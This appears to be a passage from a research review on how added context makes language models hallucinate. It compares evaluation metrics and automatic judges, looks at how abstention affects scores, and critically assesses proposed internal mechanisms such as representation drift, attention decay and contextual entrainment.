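For the one-word reference "1912", the answer "It sank in 1912" scores 0.40 and passes, while "The Titanic sank in April 1912" scores about 0.29 (2/7) and fails.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE-L with human labels for 200 answers from Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, also flagged 95.7% of the wrong answers, and 73.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Refusals counted as wrong throughout.

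The researchers deliberately included many cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers. A broader comparison used GPT-4o mini's labels as the standard and averaged results over three question-answering datasets. By that standard, 73% of the Llama 3.1 8B answers that ROUGE flagged were wrong, as were 63% of the Mistral answers it flagged. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, did worse, at 61% and 59%.

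Poor labels can also make a hallucination detector look better than it is. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. With ROUGE labels, the detector had a 0.852 probability of ranking a randomly chosen hallucinated answer from Mistral above a good one. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the probability was only 0.584, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's figure of a 45.9% drop divides the difference by the lower probability; dividing by the higher one gives 31.5%. In another test, repeating the sentences in the answers raised a detection score from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no facts.

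Janiak and colleagues also found that answers of more than 100 tokens scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether or not they were accurate. A fall in the score after a long conversation may therefore mean only that the answers got longer.

### How often automatic judges agree with people

A judge model can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently, but it also makes mistakes. To test their judge, Fan and colleagues had two people check more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses on research questions. The researchers compared the automatic methods in the table with labels that the two people agreed on.

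| Comparison | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE, an earlier automatic method, reads only short extracts from Google results, while HalluHard's judge can open the full source. The judge's 6-point advantage over SAFE is a difference of about seven claims. On 100 legal claims, one person agreed with HalluHard's judge 94% of the time about whether the authority existed and 86% about whether it supported the claim. That person was reviewing the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement.

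Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 and not 644, while a person accepted it. The two people also differed on whether a source had to use the claim's own terms or just express the same idea.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies, and it agreed with the majority of three people on 84.5% of them. FActScore, which checks each claim against a single Wikipedia page, agreed with the majority on 70.0%. It can reject a true claim about who directed a film because the page about one of the actors doesn't name the director. The researchers' own method, which checks Wikipedia first and then Google, agreed on 89.3%.

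Human labels aren't always a reliable standard. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims and agreed on only 73.0%. GPT-5 nano agreed with each student about as often, on 76.5% of claims with one and 77.0% with the other. An experiment that relied on any of these labels could easily miss a small effect of context.

Errors that stay the same with and without added text are the less serious problem. Let a be the share of good claims that a judge wrongly flags and b the share of false claims that it misses. If the true hallucination rate is t, the measured rate is

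t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

If a judge wrongly flags 12% of hallucination-free answers and misses 12% of hallucinated ones, a true rise in the hallucination rate from 10% to 20% is measured as a rise from 19.6% to 27.2%. Both measured rates are too high, but the measured increase is too small, at 7.6 percentage points instead of 10. If the context instead changes the wording of the answers so that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the hallucination-free ones, the measured rate rises from 19.6% to 26.8% even though the true rate stays at 10%.

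In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic judges from 2024 on 14 sets of claims with human labels. When unsupported claims in summaries and long answers shared many word pairs with the source, the judges caught only about half of them. The judges also tended to reject well-supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. Context that leads a model to quote or paraphrase more could therefore change the measured hallucination rate even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

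Two judges with similar overall accuracy can also flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, were correct about equally often, but on 5 of the 14 sets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged. Judging errors can also have a larger effect on response-level results. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the systems' error rates by up to 12.9 points when measured by claim and up to 29.8 points when measured by response.

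*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that the scores of judges such as GPT-5 mini varied widely when only the judge's prompt changed.

### Detectors work better on some tasks than others

A detector that works well on short answers and badly on dialogue can create a false difference between the tasks or hide a real one. Chundru and Biswas (September 2026) trained a small classifier on HaluEval, a benchmark of 30,000 responses, in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Half of the responses contain hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of hallucinated responses it catches. The last column gives the score for the same classifier without the source text.

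| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Chundru and Biswas suggest that dialogue is harder because the replies are shorter and less explicit. They also take the overall drop in score without the source as confirmation that the classifier compares a response with its source. The summarisation result supports this, but the question-answering result doesn't, because a classifier that scores 0.96 without the source must get nearly all the information it uses from the question and answer. Some of ChatGPT's false answers may be implausible even without the source to check against, or may have a recognisable style.

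On a set of biomedical claims, the classifier was barely better than chance. That could reflect the new subject as well as the loss of ChatGPT's style. The printed summarisation scores are also slightly inconsistent. If half of the test summaries contain hallucinations, as the paper's description implies, an accuracy of 94.0% allows an F1 of at most 0.943, which is below the printed F1. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the drop to 0.73.

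Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared several metrics with HaluEval's labels and found that the gap between tasks depends on the metric. A version of BERTScore that compares the response with its source scored 0.83 on question answering and 0.61 on dialogue, where random guessing scores 0.50. GPT-4 scored lower on question answering (0.66) than on dialogue (0.74), though its scores use a different scale and aren't directly comparable with those for BERTScore. A study that used only one of these metrics could therefore draw a conclusion about dialogue that a study using the other would not.

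### Room to say "I don't know"

The number of false answers can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA's short questions.

| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If added text changed a single model's behaviour this much, its accuracy score would rise slightly despite the extra wrong answers.

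Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in October 2026 with a benchmark that removes the key fact from a document. Each question appears once with a sufficient document and once with an insufficient one, and the models may say "I don't know" both times. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy with sufficient documents from 78.5% to 81.4%. But the share of questions it answered with insufficient documents also rose, from 27.9% to 56.6%. Some of those answers were correct from memory. A test without the insufficient documents would show only the improvement in accuracy.

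Scoring methods also differ in how they treat abstentions. Kulkarni and colleagues found that early Gemma models often declined to answer. BERTScore rated these models poorly, while GPT-4 rated them higher because it recognised their abstentions.

How often models abstain also depends on the format of the answer. Besides the long conversations in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. Some were about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of a little-known artwork, and others were about things that don't exist, such as an invented mountain. The models abstained much more often on these short questions than in their long answers. They were also more likely to abstain when an artwork or research paper was invented than when it was real but obscure.

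This doesn't prove that long answers discourage abstention, because the questions and instructions also differed. In the long conversations, the models had to support factual claims with citations, which may have led them to produce claims and references.

The two formats also count abstentions differently. Suppose a user needs ten facts, and the model says it doesn't know five of them and gets two of the other five wrong. In ten short answers, the hallucination rate is two out of ten, or 20%. In HalluHard's long answers, the model that extracts claims skips expressions of uncertainty, so the rate would be two out of five, or 40%.

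Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 facts from 600 Wikipedia articles. The models answered a separate question about each fact, and also answered longer questions that each asked for five of the same facts about one topic. Almost all of the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the longer answers, average accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

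Judge errors are unlikely to explain the 21-point fall, since the judge agreed with a person on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. But some of the fall may occur because facts later in the questions are harder. Comparing the separate answers for each position could test this. The labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", so the results don't show how many of the lost facts were false and how many were missing.

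The models were also less likely to get a fact right after several wrong ones, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret as errors compounding. However, half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and long runs of errors would be common on the obscure topics even if no error influenced the next.

Multiple choice makes changes look smaller, because a model can guess. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest, its expected score is

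k + (1 − k)/m.

Suppose added text reduces the share of items a model knows from 80% to 60%, and the model guesses at random on the rest. An exact free-text test would show a drop of 20 points, but a test with four options would show a drop of only 15, from 85% to 70%, because a quarter of the guesses would be correct. Unless one of the options is "I don't know", the score also can't distinguish a confident false belief from a forced guess.

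### What a fair comparison would hold constant

An experimenter could compare question answering, dialogue and reasoning fairly by building all three tasks around the same facts. If the fact is the year the Titanic sank, the question would be "When did the Titanic sink?" In the dialogue, a user who has just seen a film about the ship could ask what year the film was set in. The reasoning problem could ask how many years passed between the sinking and the start of the First World War.

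Using the same facts matters because models can respond to the type of question as well as to the context. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on single-fact questions with sufficient documents and multi-step questions with insufficient ones. The trained model learned to respond to the type of question and mostly ignored whether the document contained the answer. It abstained on 95.6% of multi-step questions with sufficient documents and answered 83.2% of single-fact questions with insufficient ones.

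Each task would run several times with the same added text and several times without it, and every prompt would use the same wording to offer the option to abstain. The replies would contain the same number of factual claims, or only the target fact would be scored. The same judge would label that fact as right, wrong, missing or an abstention, without being told whether the model had seen the added text. People would check a sample of the labels from every task, with and without the added text, because a judge that is reliable on short answers may be less reliable on dialogue.

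Absolute and relative changes could give different impressions. If added text raised wrong answers from 10% to 20% in question answering and from 20% to 30% in dialogue, both would rise by 10 points, but errors would double in question answering and rise by half in dialogue. Reports therefore need to give the baselines alongside the changes. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues kept the facts constant, and Zhang and colleagues kept the question and the option to abstain constant, but both tested only question answering.

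## Proposed mechanisms and the measurements behind them

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how text placed before a question affects the computation inside a model and therefore its answer. These explanations differ in which kinds of added text should do harm. Most of the supporting evidence is correlational, but some studies have also altered the inside of a model and recorded the effect on its answers.

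### Hidden states, attention and interventions

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. The model's layers update these hidden states in turn. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities.

Attention carries information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads (Llama 2 7B has 1,024 in total), and each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on "Australia", most of the information it adds to the current hidden state comes from that token. The layers also contain feed-forward networks, which process each token separately and which researchers regard as the main store of facts learned in training.

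Adding text always changes the attention weights, because they add up to 1 and any weight on the new text reduces the weight on the rest. A change inside the model is therefore evidence of hallucination only if it differs between answers that stay right and answers that go wrong. The best test is an intervention, in which the researcher leaves the added text in place, reverses the internal change and checks whether the right answer returns.

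### Representation drift

Wei and colleagues proposed that context pushes a model's internal state further and further from its starting point until the model hallucinates. They measured this representation drift in the six small models that answered TruthfulQA questions after up to fifteen snippets. If h₀ is the final hidden state for the question alone and hₜ is the one after t snippets, the cosine drift is

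1 − (h₀ · hₜ) / (|h₀| |hₜ|).

The drift is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Wei and colleagues report that drift rose with each round and levelled off after five to seven, but several of their printed cosine figures fall. For Falcon 3 7B with relevant snippets, drift fell from 0.343 in round 1 to 0.307 in round 15. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B with irrelevant snippets, it fell from 0.139 in round 1 to 0.063 in round 9, while the reported hallucination rate rose from 0.90 to 1.00. By this measure, the model's state moved back towards its starting point as its answers supposedly got worse.

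The study also compared attention patterns, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two patterns P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/M(i)).

The pattern for the question alone has fewer entries than the one with snippets, so Wei and colleagues filled the missing positions with values close to zero. The divergence rose to about 0.69 in every model. The researchers call this value an "attention-locking" threshold, beyond which hallucinations become fixed and resist correction.

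But 0.69 is about the highest value the formula can give with natural logarithms, where two patterns that don't overlap at all have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. The paper gives the maximum as 1, which is correct for base-2 logarithms, but doesn't name the base it used. Natural logarithms fit the results much better, since the printed values cluster just below 0.693 and none is above 0.6916.

Length alone can push the divergence towards this ceiling. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a question of 20 tokens, and then evenly over a longer prompt of N tokens. With r = 20/N, the formula simplifies to

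JS = ln 2 + ½[r ln r − (1 + r) ln(1 + r)].

| Length of the longer prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.53 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.67 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.69 |

In this example, the model treats every token alike throughout, so nothing "locks". A model that ignored the snippets would have an even higher divergence, because the measure compares attention patterns position by position and the snippets push the question to later positions. If all the attention stayed on the question, the two patterns would not overlap and the divergence would be exactly ln 2.

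Real attention is far from even, so the example can't show that length explains everything in the study, but the published figures suggest that it explains a lot. In round 11 with irrelevant snippets, all six models have the same divergence, 0.6912. The study's other comparison of attention patterns, a rank correlation, is even more suspicious. On the irrelevant track, the two Qwen models have the same correlation to four decimal places in every printed round, and so do the two Falcon models and the two Llama models. Models from one family normally split text into the same tokens, so these matches would be expected if the correlation depended only on the number of tokens, but very unlikely if it depended on how each model ranked them.

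A fourth measure, attention entropy, shows how widely attention is spread. It equals ln n when a model attends evenly to n tokens, so it too tends to rise as a prompt gets longer.

The paper claims causal evidence that drift raises the risk of hallucination, but the researchers changed only the prompt, not the hidden states or the attention. They also report a correlation of −0.66 between "locking" and how easily a hallucination can be corrected, though they didn't try to correct a model in either phase of the study. A fair test of the drift account would add meaningless text of the same length and compare the drift for answers that stayed right with the drift for answers that went wrong.

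### Probes that still work after hundreds of turns

The 2026 TriviaQA chats provide evidence against a strong version of the drift account. Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a hidden state h whether an answer is correct:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Training determines the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers trained the probes only on questions asked on their own, then applied them throughout chats of 400 turns. The probes' scores stayed level, though they should have fallen if the growing context had scrambled the information about correctness.

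A hidden state can still move far without affecting a probe. Suppose the state is (2, 0) for a question alone and (2, 3) after a long chat. The cosine drift is 0.45, larger than any of the Falcon or Qwen figures above, but a probe that uses only the first number gives the same result both times. The TriviaQA result is therefore compatible with a lot of drift, as long as the drift preserves the information about correctness that the probe depends on.

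Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues also found that most probes scored lower when reference answers replaced the models' own replies in the history. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar replies disturb the internal representations. The score they used, the area under the precision-recall curve, complicates this interpretation because a random probe's score roughly equals the share of correct answers, which fell after the replacement.

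| Model | Correct answers → probe score, own history | Correct answers → probe score, reference history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.18 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.39 → 0.84 |

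For Qwen3 4B, the probe beat chance by 0.36 with the model's own history and by 0.45 with the reference history. The margin over chance was smaller with the reference history for only one of the seven models, Gemma 3 1B, by 0.01. Subtracting chance is a rough correction, but it removes most of the evidence that the reference answers made the hidden states harder to read, and the models' extra errors remain unexplained.

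These probes were not tested on text that argued for a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* did use misleading passages, but it compared its probes with other detectors on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of maths questions, not on the questions with those passages.

### Truth-related directions that flip during a conversation

Conversation about the topic of a question has a very different effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded the hidden state at "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was true.

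Their first probe began to rate false answers as true when the user declared it "opposite day" and the chat included a few deliberately false answers. It may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give instead of which one was correct. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, and the resulting probe did not make this error under such instructions.

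They then replayed scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model's character describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In another, it discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, rating false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy changed similarly.

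| Questions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness of the model | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The topic-specific sets seem to have been small, since 86.4% and 36.4% correspond to 19 and 8 answers out of 22. The correct answers to some questions about consciousness are also debatable, which is one reason the researchers included the chakras.

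Two results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model represents answers according to the role it is playing. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect than the conversations. The researchers don't interpret the reversal as a change in what the model knows. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and there was little change in the 4B model.

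Conversation that takes a position on the question can reverse the truth-related direction, but unrelated conversation leaves it usable. The TriviaQA probes fit this pattern, because every question was unrelated to the ones before it.

The causal role of this direction is still unknown. The researchers measured it after the answer was in the text, so what they measured can't have produced that answer. They also pushed hidden states along a chosen direction before the model answered, and the same push sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. This is a reason for caution about correcting hallucinations this way, but it doesn't show that the reversal causes false answers.

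### Concepts that incoherent text activates

Another proposal is that models impose meaning on input that has little. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a short list of active "concepts". When they shuffled the words of a text, the small language model Pythia 160M activated more concepts than for the original, an average of 81 more in the most affected layer. Shuffling single words had a larger effect than shuffling blocks of 30.

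The researchers then had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 ordinary articles, and an automatic scorer rated each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). Concepts active while the model read an article, before it began the summary, predicted about 27% of the variation in these ratings. When the researchers switched off the ten concepts most closely associated with hallucination, out of 16,384, the average rating of the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

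Part of that improvement may come from choosing the worst summaries, which almost any disturbance would tend to improve. Switching off ten random concepts, or running the same articles through the autoencoder without removing anything, would show how large that part is. The study also doesn't directly connect its two halves, because the shuffled texts were not the ones that Gemma summarised. If incoherent input reliably led to false statements, random letters before a question should lower accuracy, but 10,000 tokens of them left GPT-4.1's average accuracy unchanged.

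### Attention moving away from the source

As a model writes, its own words receive a growing share of its attention. Some researchers argue that this makes it rely less on the instructions or document it was given. Some of the decline in attention to the source follows from the length of the reply alone. If a model attends evenly to every token in a 500-token document and its own reply, the document's share falls from 100% to 50% by the time the reply reaches 500 tokens.

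Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used a measure that avoids this problem. For each head, they calculated the average weight per token on the supplied context and on the newly written text. The lookback ratio is

average weight on context / (average weight on context + average weight on new text).

The lookback ratio equals 0.5 when an attention head gives the context and the generated text the same average attention per token, whatever their lengths. A simple classifier learned to recognise hallucinated passages from the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, using labels from GPT-4o. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the classifier had an 85.3% chance of ranking a faithful passage above a hallucinated one. That fell to 66.1% when it judged fixed chunks of eight tokens instead of passages with known boundaries.

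Attention carries information about hallucination in more than one task, and *LEMON* (October 2026) still describes the ratio as a predictor. But the classifier can give each attention head a positive or negative weight, so its success doesn't mean that more attention to the source is always better.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to reduce hallucination. At each step, the model generated eight candidate chunks, and they kept the one the classifier scored best. The share of faithful summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, and correct answers to questions rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. For second replies in a chat, a rating of faithfulness to the conversation rose from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10. These gains are not evidence that attention decay causes the errors, because the method selects among texts without changing the model's attention, and a checker that read only the text did about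 as well on summaries and questions.

*SINKTRACK* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) intervenes more directly by inserting information from the prompt or image into the hidden state of the prompt's first token. This token is a marker with almost no meaning, but models attend strongly to it throughout generation, a pattern known as an attention sink. The insertion is meant to keep the information available as the model writes. The table shows accuracy with a direct question, with an instruction to think step by step, and with SINKTRACK.

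| Model and task | Direct | Step by step | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading questions (SQuAD2.0) | 78.7% | 58.2% | 79.8% |
| MiniCPM3 4B, reading questions (SQuAD2.0) | 62.9% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions in conversation (QuAC) | 52.5% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions in conversation (QuAC) | 49.5% | 36.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reasoning about images (M3CoT) | 39.2% | 44.1% | 66.9% |
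| Gemma 3 12B, reasoning about images (M3CoT) | 41.9% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, objects in images (POPE) | 78.2% | 83.7% | 85.5% |

The 21.6-point gain on SQuAD2.0 in the abstract is over step-by-step prompting, which had made Llama much worse. The gain over asking the question directly is 1.1 points. Qwen's image results are more impressive, but Gemma barely improved on M3CoT.

If attention decay were the problem, the method should help more as a conversation gets longer. But for Llama on QuAC, its lead over direct questions shrank from 5.3 points when the test covered only the first turn to 3.8 with two turns, 2.5 with three and 1.1 with the full conversations. Liu and colleagues say the advantage often widens, but that is true only in comparison with step-by-step prompting.

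The method also leaves attention almost unchanged, which the researchers present as a strength. But an experiment that adds information to a token without restoring the lost attention can't show that the loss caused the errors. Testing that would require increasing the attention weight on the source and changing nothing else. The decay account fits the finding that long summaries tend to get less faithful towards the end, though there are other possible explanations for that finding.

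### Supplied text against stored knowledge

A model answering from a document has two sources, the document and what it learned in training, and they can disagree. In an example from 2023, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a correction called context-aware decoding. The program runs the model with and without the document and adjusts each token's logit:

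adjusted = with document + α × (with document − without document).

Suppose that with the document, "two" scores 2.0 and "three" scores 1.5, so the model outputs "two". Without the document, the scores are 3.0 and 0. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 1.0 for "two" and 3.0 for "three", so the model outputs "three" instead.

The method raised an automatic score for the factual consistency of LLaMA 30B's news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a substituted name, the same model's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The answer marked correct in NQ-Swap is the false, substituted name, so the method makes context-induced hallucination more likely when the document is wrong.

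The formula also amplifies the influence of irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues note that if context has no effect on the original scores, it has none on the adjusted ones. But irrelevant text often shifts the scores slightly, and α = 1 doubles every shift. A negative α reduces the document's influence, and α = −1 removes it entirely. No single setting can increase the influence of good documents and reduce that of bad ones, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

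In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) traced the competition to parts of the model. They used labelled answers, news summaries and descriptions written from data, all produced by Llama 2 7B when given accurate source text. In hallucinated responses, the later feed-forward networks changed the model's predictions more than they did in faithful ones, and "copying heads", which carry words over from earlier text, had less influence on what the model wrote.

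Adding noise to the copying heads' attention or strengthening those feed-forward networks made faithful responses less likely, while the same changes to other parts of the model had a smaller effect. The researchers then strengthened the heads and weakened the networks during generation whenever a detector flagged a likely hallucination. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, this made the responses of three Llama models somewhat more truthful.

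This is some of the better causal evidence from outside question answering, though it concerns errors a model makes despite having a correct source. It also weakens the attention-decay account. Sun and colleagues found that the copying heads usually attended to the right part of the source, and that the model lost the information later in the computation, which attention weights alone would not reveal.

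### Why words in the prompt become more likely

When the supplied text is irrelevant, a simpler mechanism may be responsible. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. The paper calls this contextual entrainment and traces it to a small set of attention heads. Setting the output of these heads to zero greatly weakened the effect, and the models answered more as they would have without the irrelevant text.

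Entrainment could explain why near-topic text does more harm than unrelated text, even if both raise the logits of the words they mention by the same amount. The increase makes a wrong answer the most likely one only if the model already gave that answer a reasonable probability. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" 0.09 and "banana" one in a million. If mentioning Sydney in the prompt adds 3 to its logit, its odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to about 0.67. If the prompt mentions a banana instead, the same increase raises the probability of "banana" to only about 20 in a million.

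However, repetition can't be the whole explanation. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, false passages misled models far more often than true passages that pointed to the same wrong option, so a passage's claims must matter as well as the words it contains.

Later studies have looked for the heads responsible in a wider range of cases. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the smallest set of heads whose removal stops the effect for whole sentences. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how far the same heads cause the effect across different kinds of fact, such as capitals and languages. Switching off heads would not be a practical remedy if each kind of fact needed its own set.

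*The Intrusion Pathway* (November 2026) reports that irrelevant text may also cause errors by weakening the model's support for the right answer, without strengthening its support for any particular wrong one. Some attention heads that normally attend to the question shifted part of their attention to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking these heads' attention from the end of the prompt to the irrelevant text raised the probability of the right answer, even though the text was still in the prompt.

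That is close to the ideal intervention, since it reverses one internal change and leaves the prompt unchanged. The measured outcome is the probability of a correct answer, which doesn't show how often a model would go from a true statement to a false one. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) applies a related method to conflicts between different kinds of input, such as text and images. Restoring attention heads one at a time to their state in a run without the conflict showed that some heads promote hallucination and others suppress it.

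### Which mechanisms fit which findings

| Proposed mechanism | Should unrelated text do harm? | Should false or near-topic text do more? | What researchers changed inside the model | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation drift | Yes, increasingly with length | Not clearly | Nothing | Short questions |
| Reversed truth direction | No | Yes | Hidden states, without testing the measured reversal | Yes-or-no questions after conversations |
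| Extra concepts | Yes, if it is incoherent | No | Ten concepts | Summaries |
| Attention decay | Yes, if it is long | No | The first token's hidden state, not attention | Reading questions, conversational questions, images |
| Stored knowledge overriding the source | No | No, it should protect against false text | Attention heads and feed-forward networks | Questions, summaries, descriptions of data |
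| Entrainment | Slightly | Yes | Attention heads | Factual prompts |
| Attention drawn from the question | Yes | Not clearly | Attention to the added text | Prompts with a known answer |

The flat error rates in the TriviaQA chats are hard to reconcile with any mechanism in which length alone does much harm. They are compatible with entrainment and with a truth direction that reverses only on the topic under discussion. Both mechanisms also fit the KnowMT-Bench results, where related planted errors did far more damage than unrelated ones. Context that draws attention away from the question could still flip individual answers without changing the average, as random letters did for GPT-4.1.

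Long reasoning probably needs its own explanations. The reduced self-checking that Rodionov and colleagues found can explain why Shakespeare text does harm even though it offers no competing answer to a maths problem. The self-conditioning in the running-total task can explain errors that follow from a model's own mistakes. Both findings come from changing or resampling text, so they don't identify which attention heads or layers are involved.

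None of these mechanisms readily explains the extra errors after correct reference answers in the TriviaQA chats. Those answers were seldom plausible answers to the next question, so entrainment should have had little effect, and the prompts were no longer than usual. A change in the style of the replies remains the most likely cause. Researchers could test this by giving a model two histories with the same facts, one in the model's own style and one in the style of the reference answers, and then blocking its attention to the earlier replies. If style causes the extra errors, blocking should remove most of the difference in error rate between the two histories.
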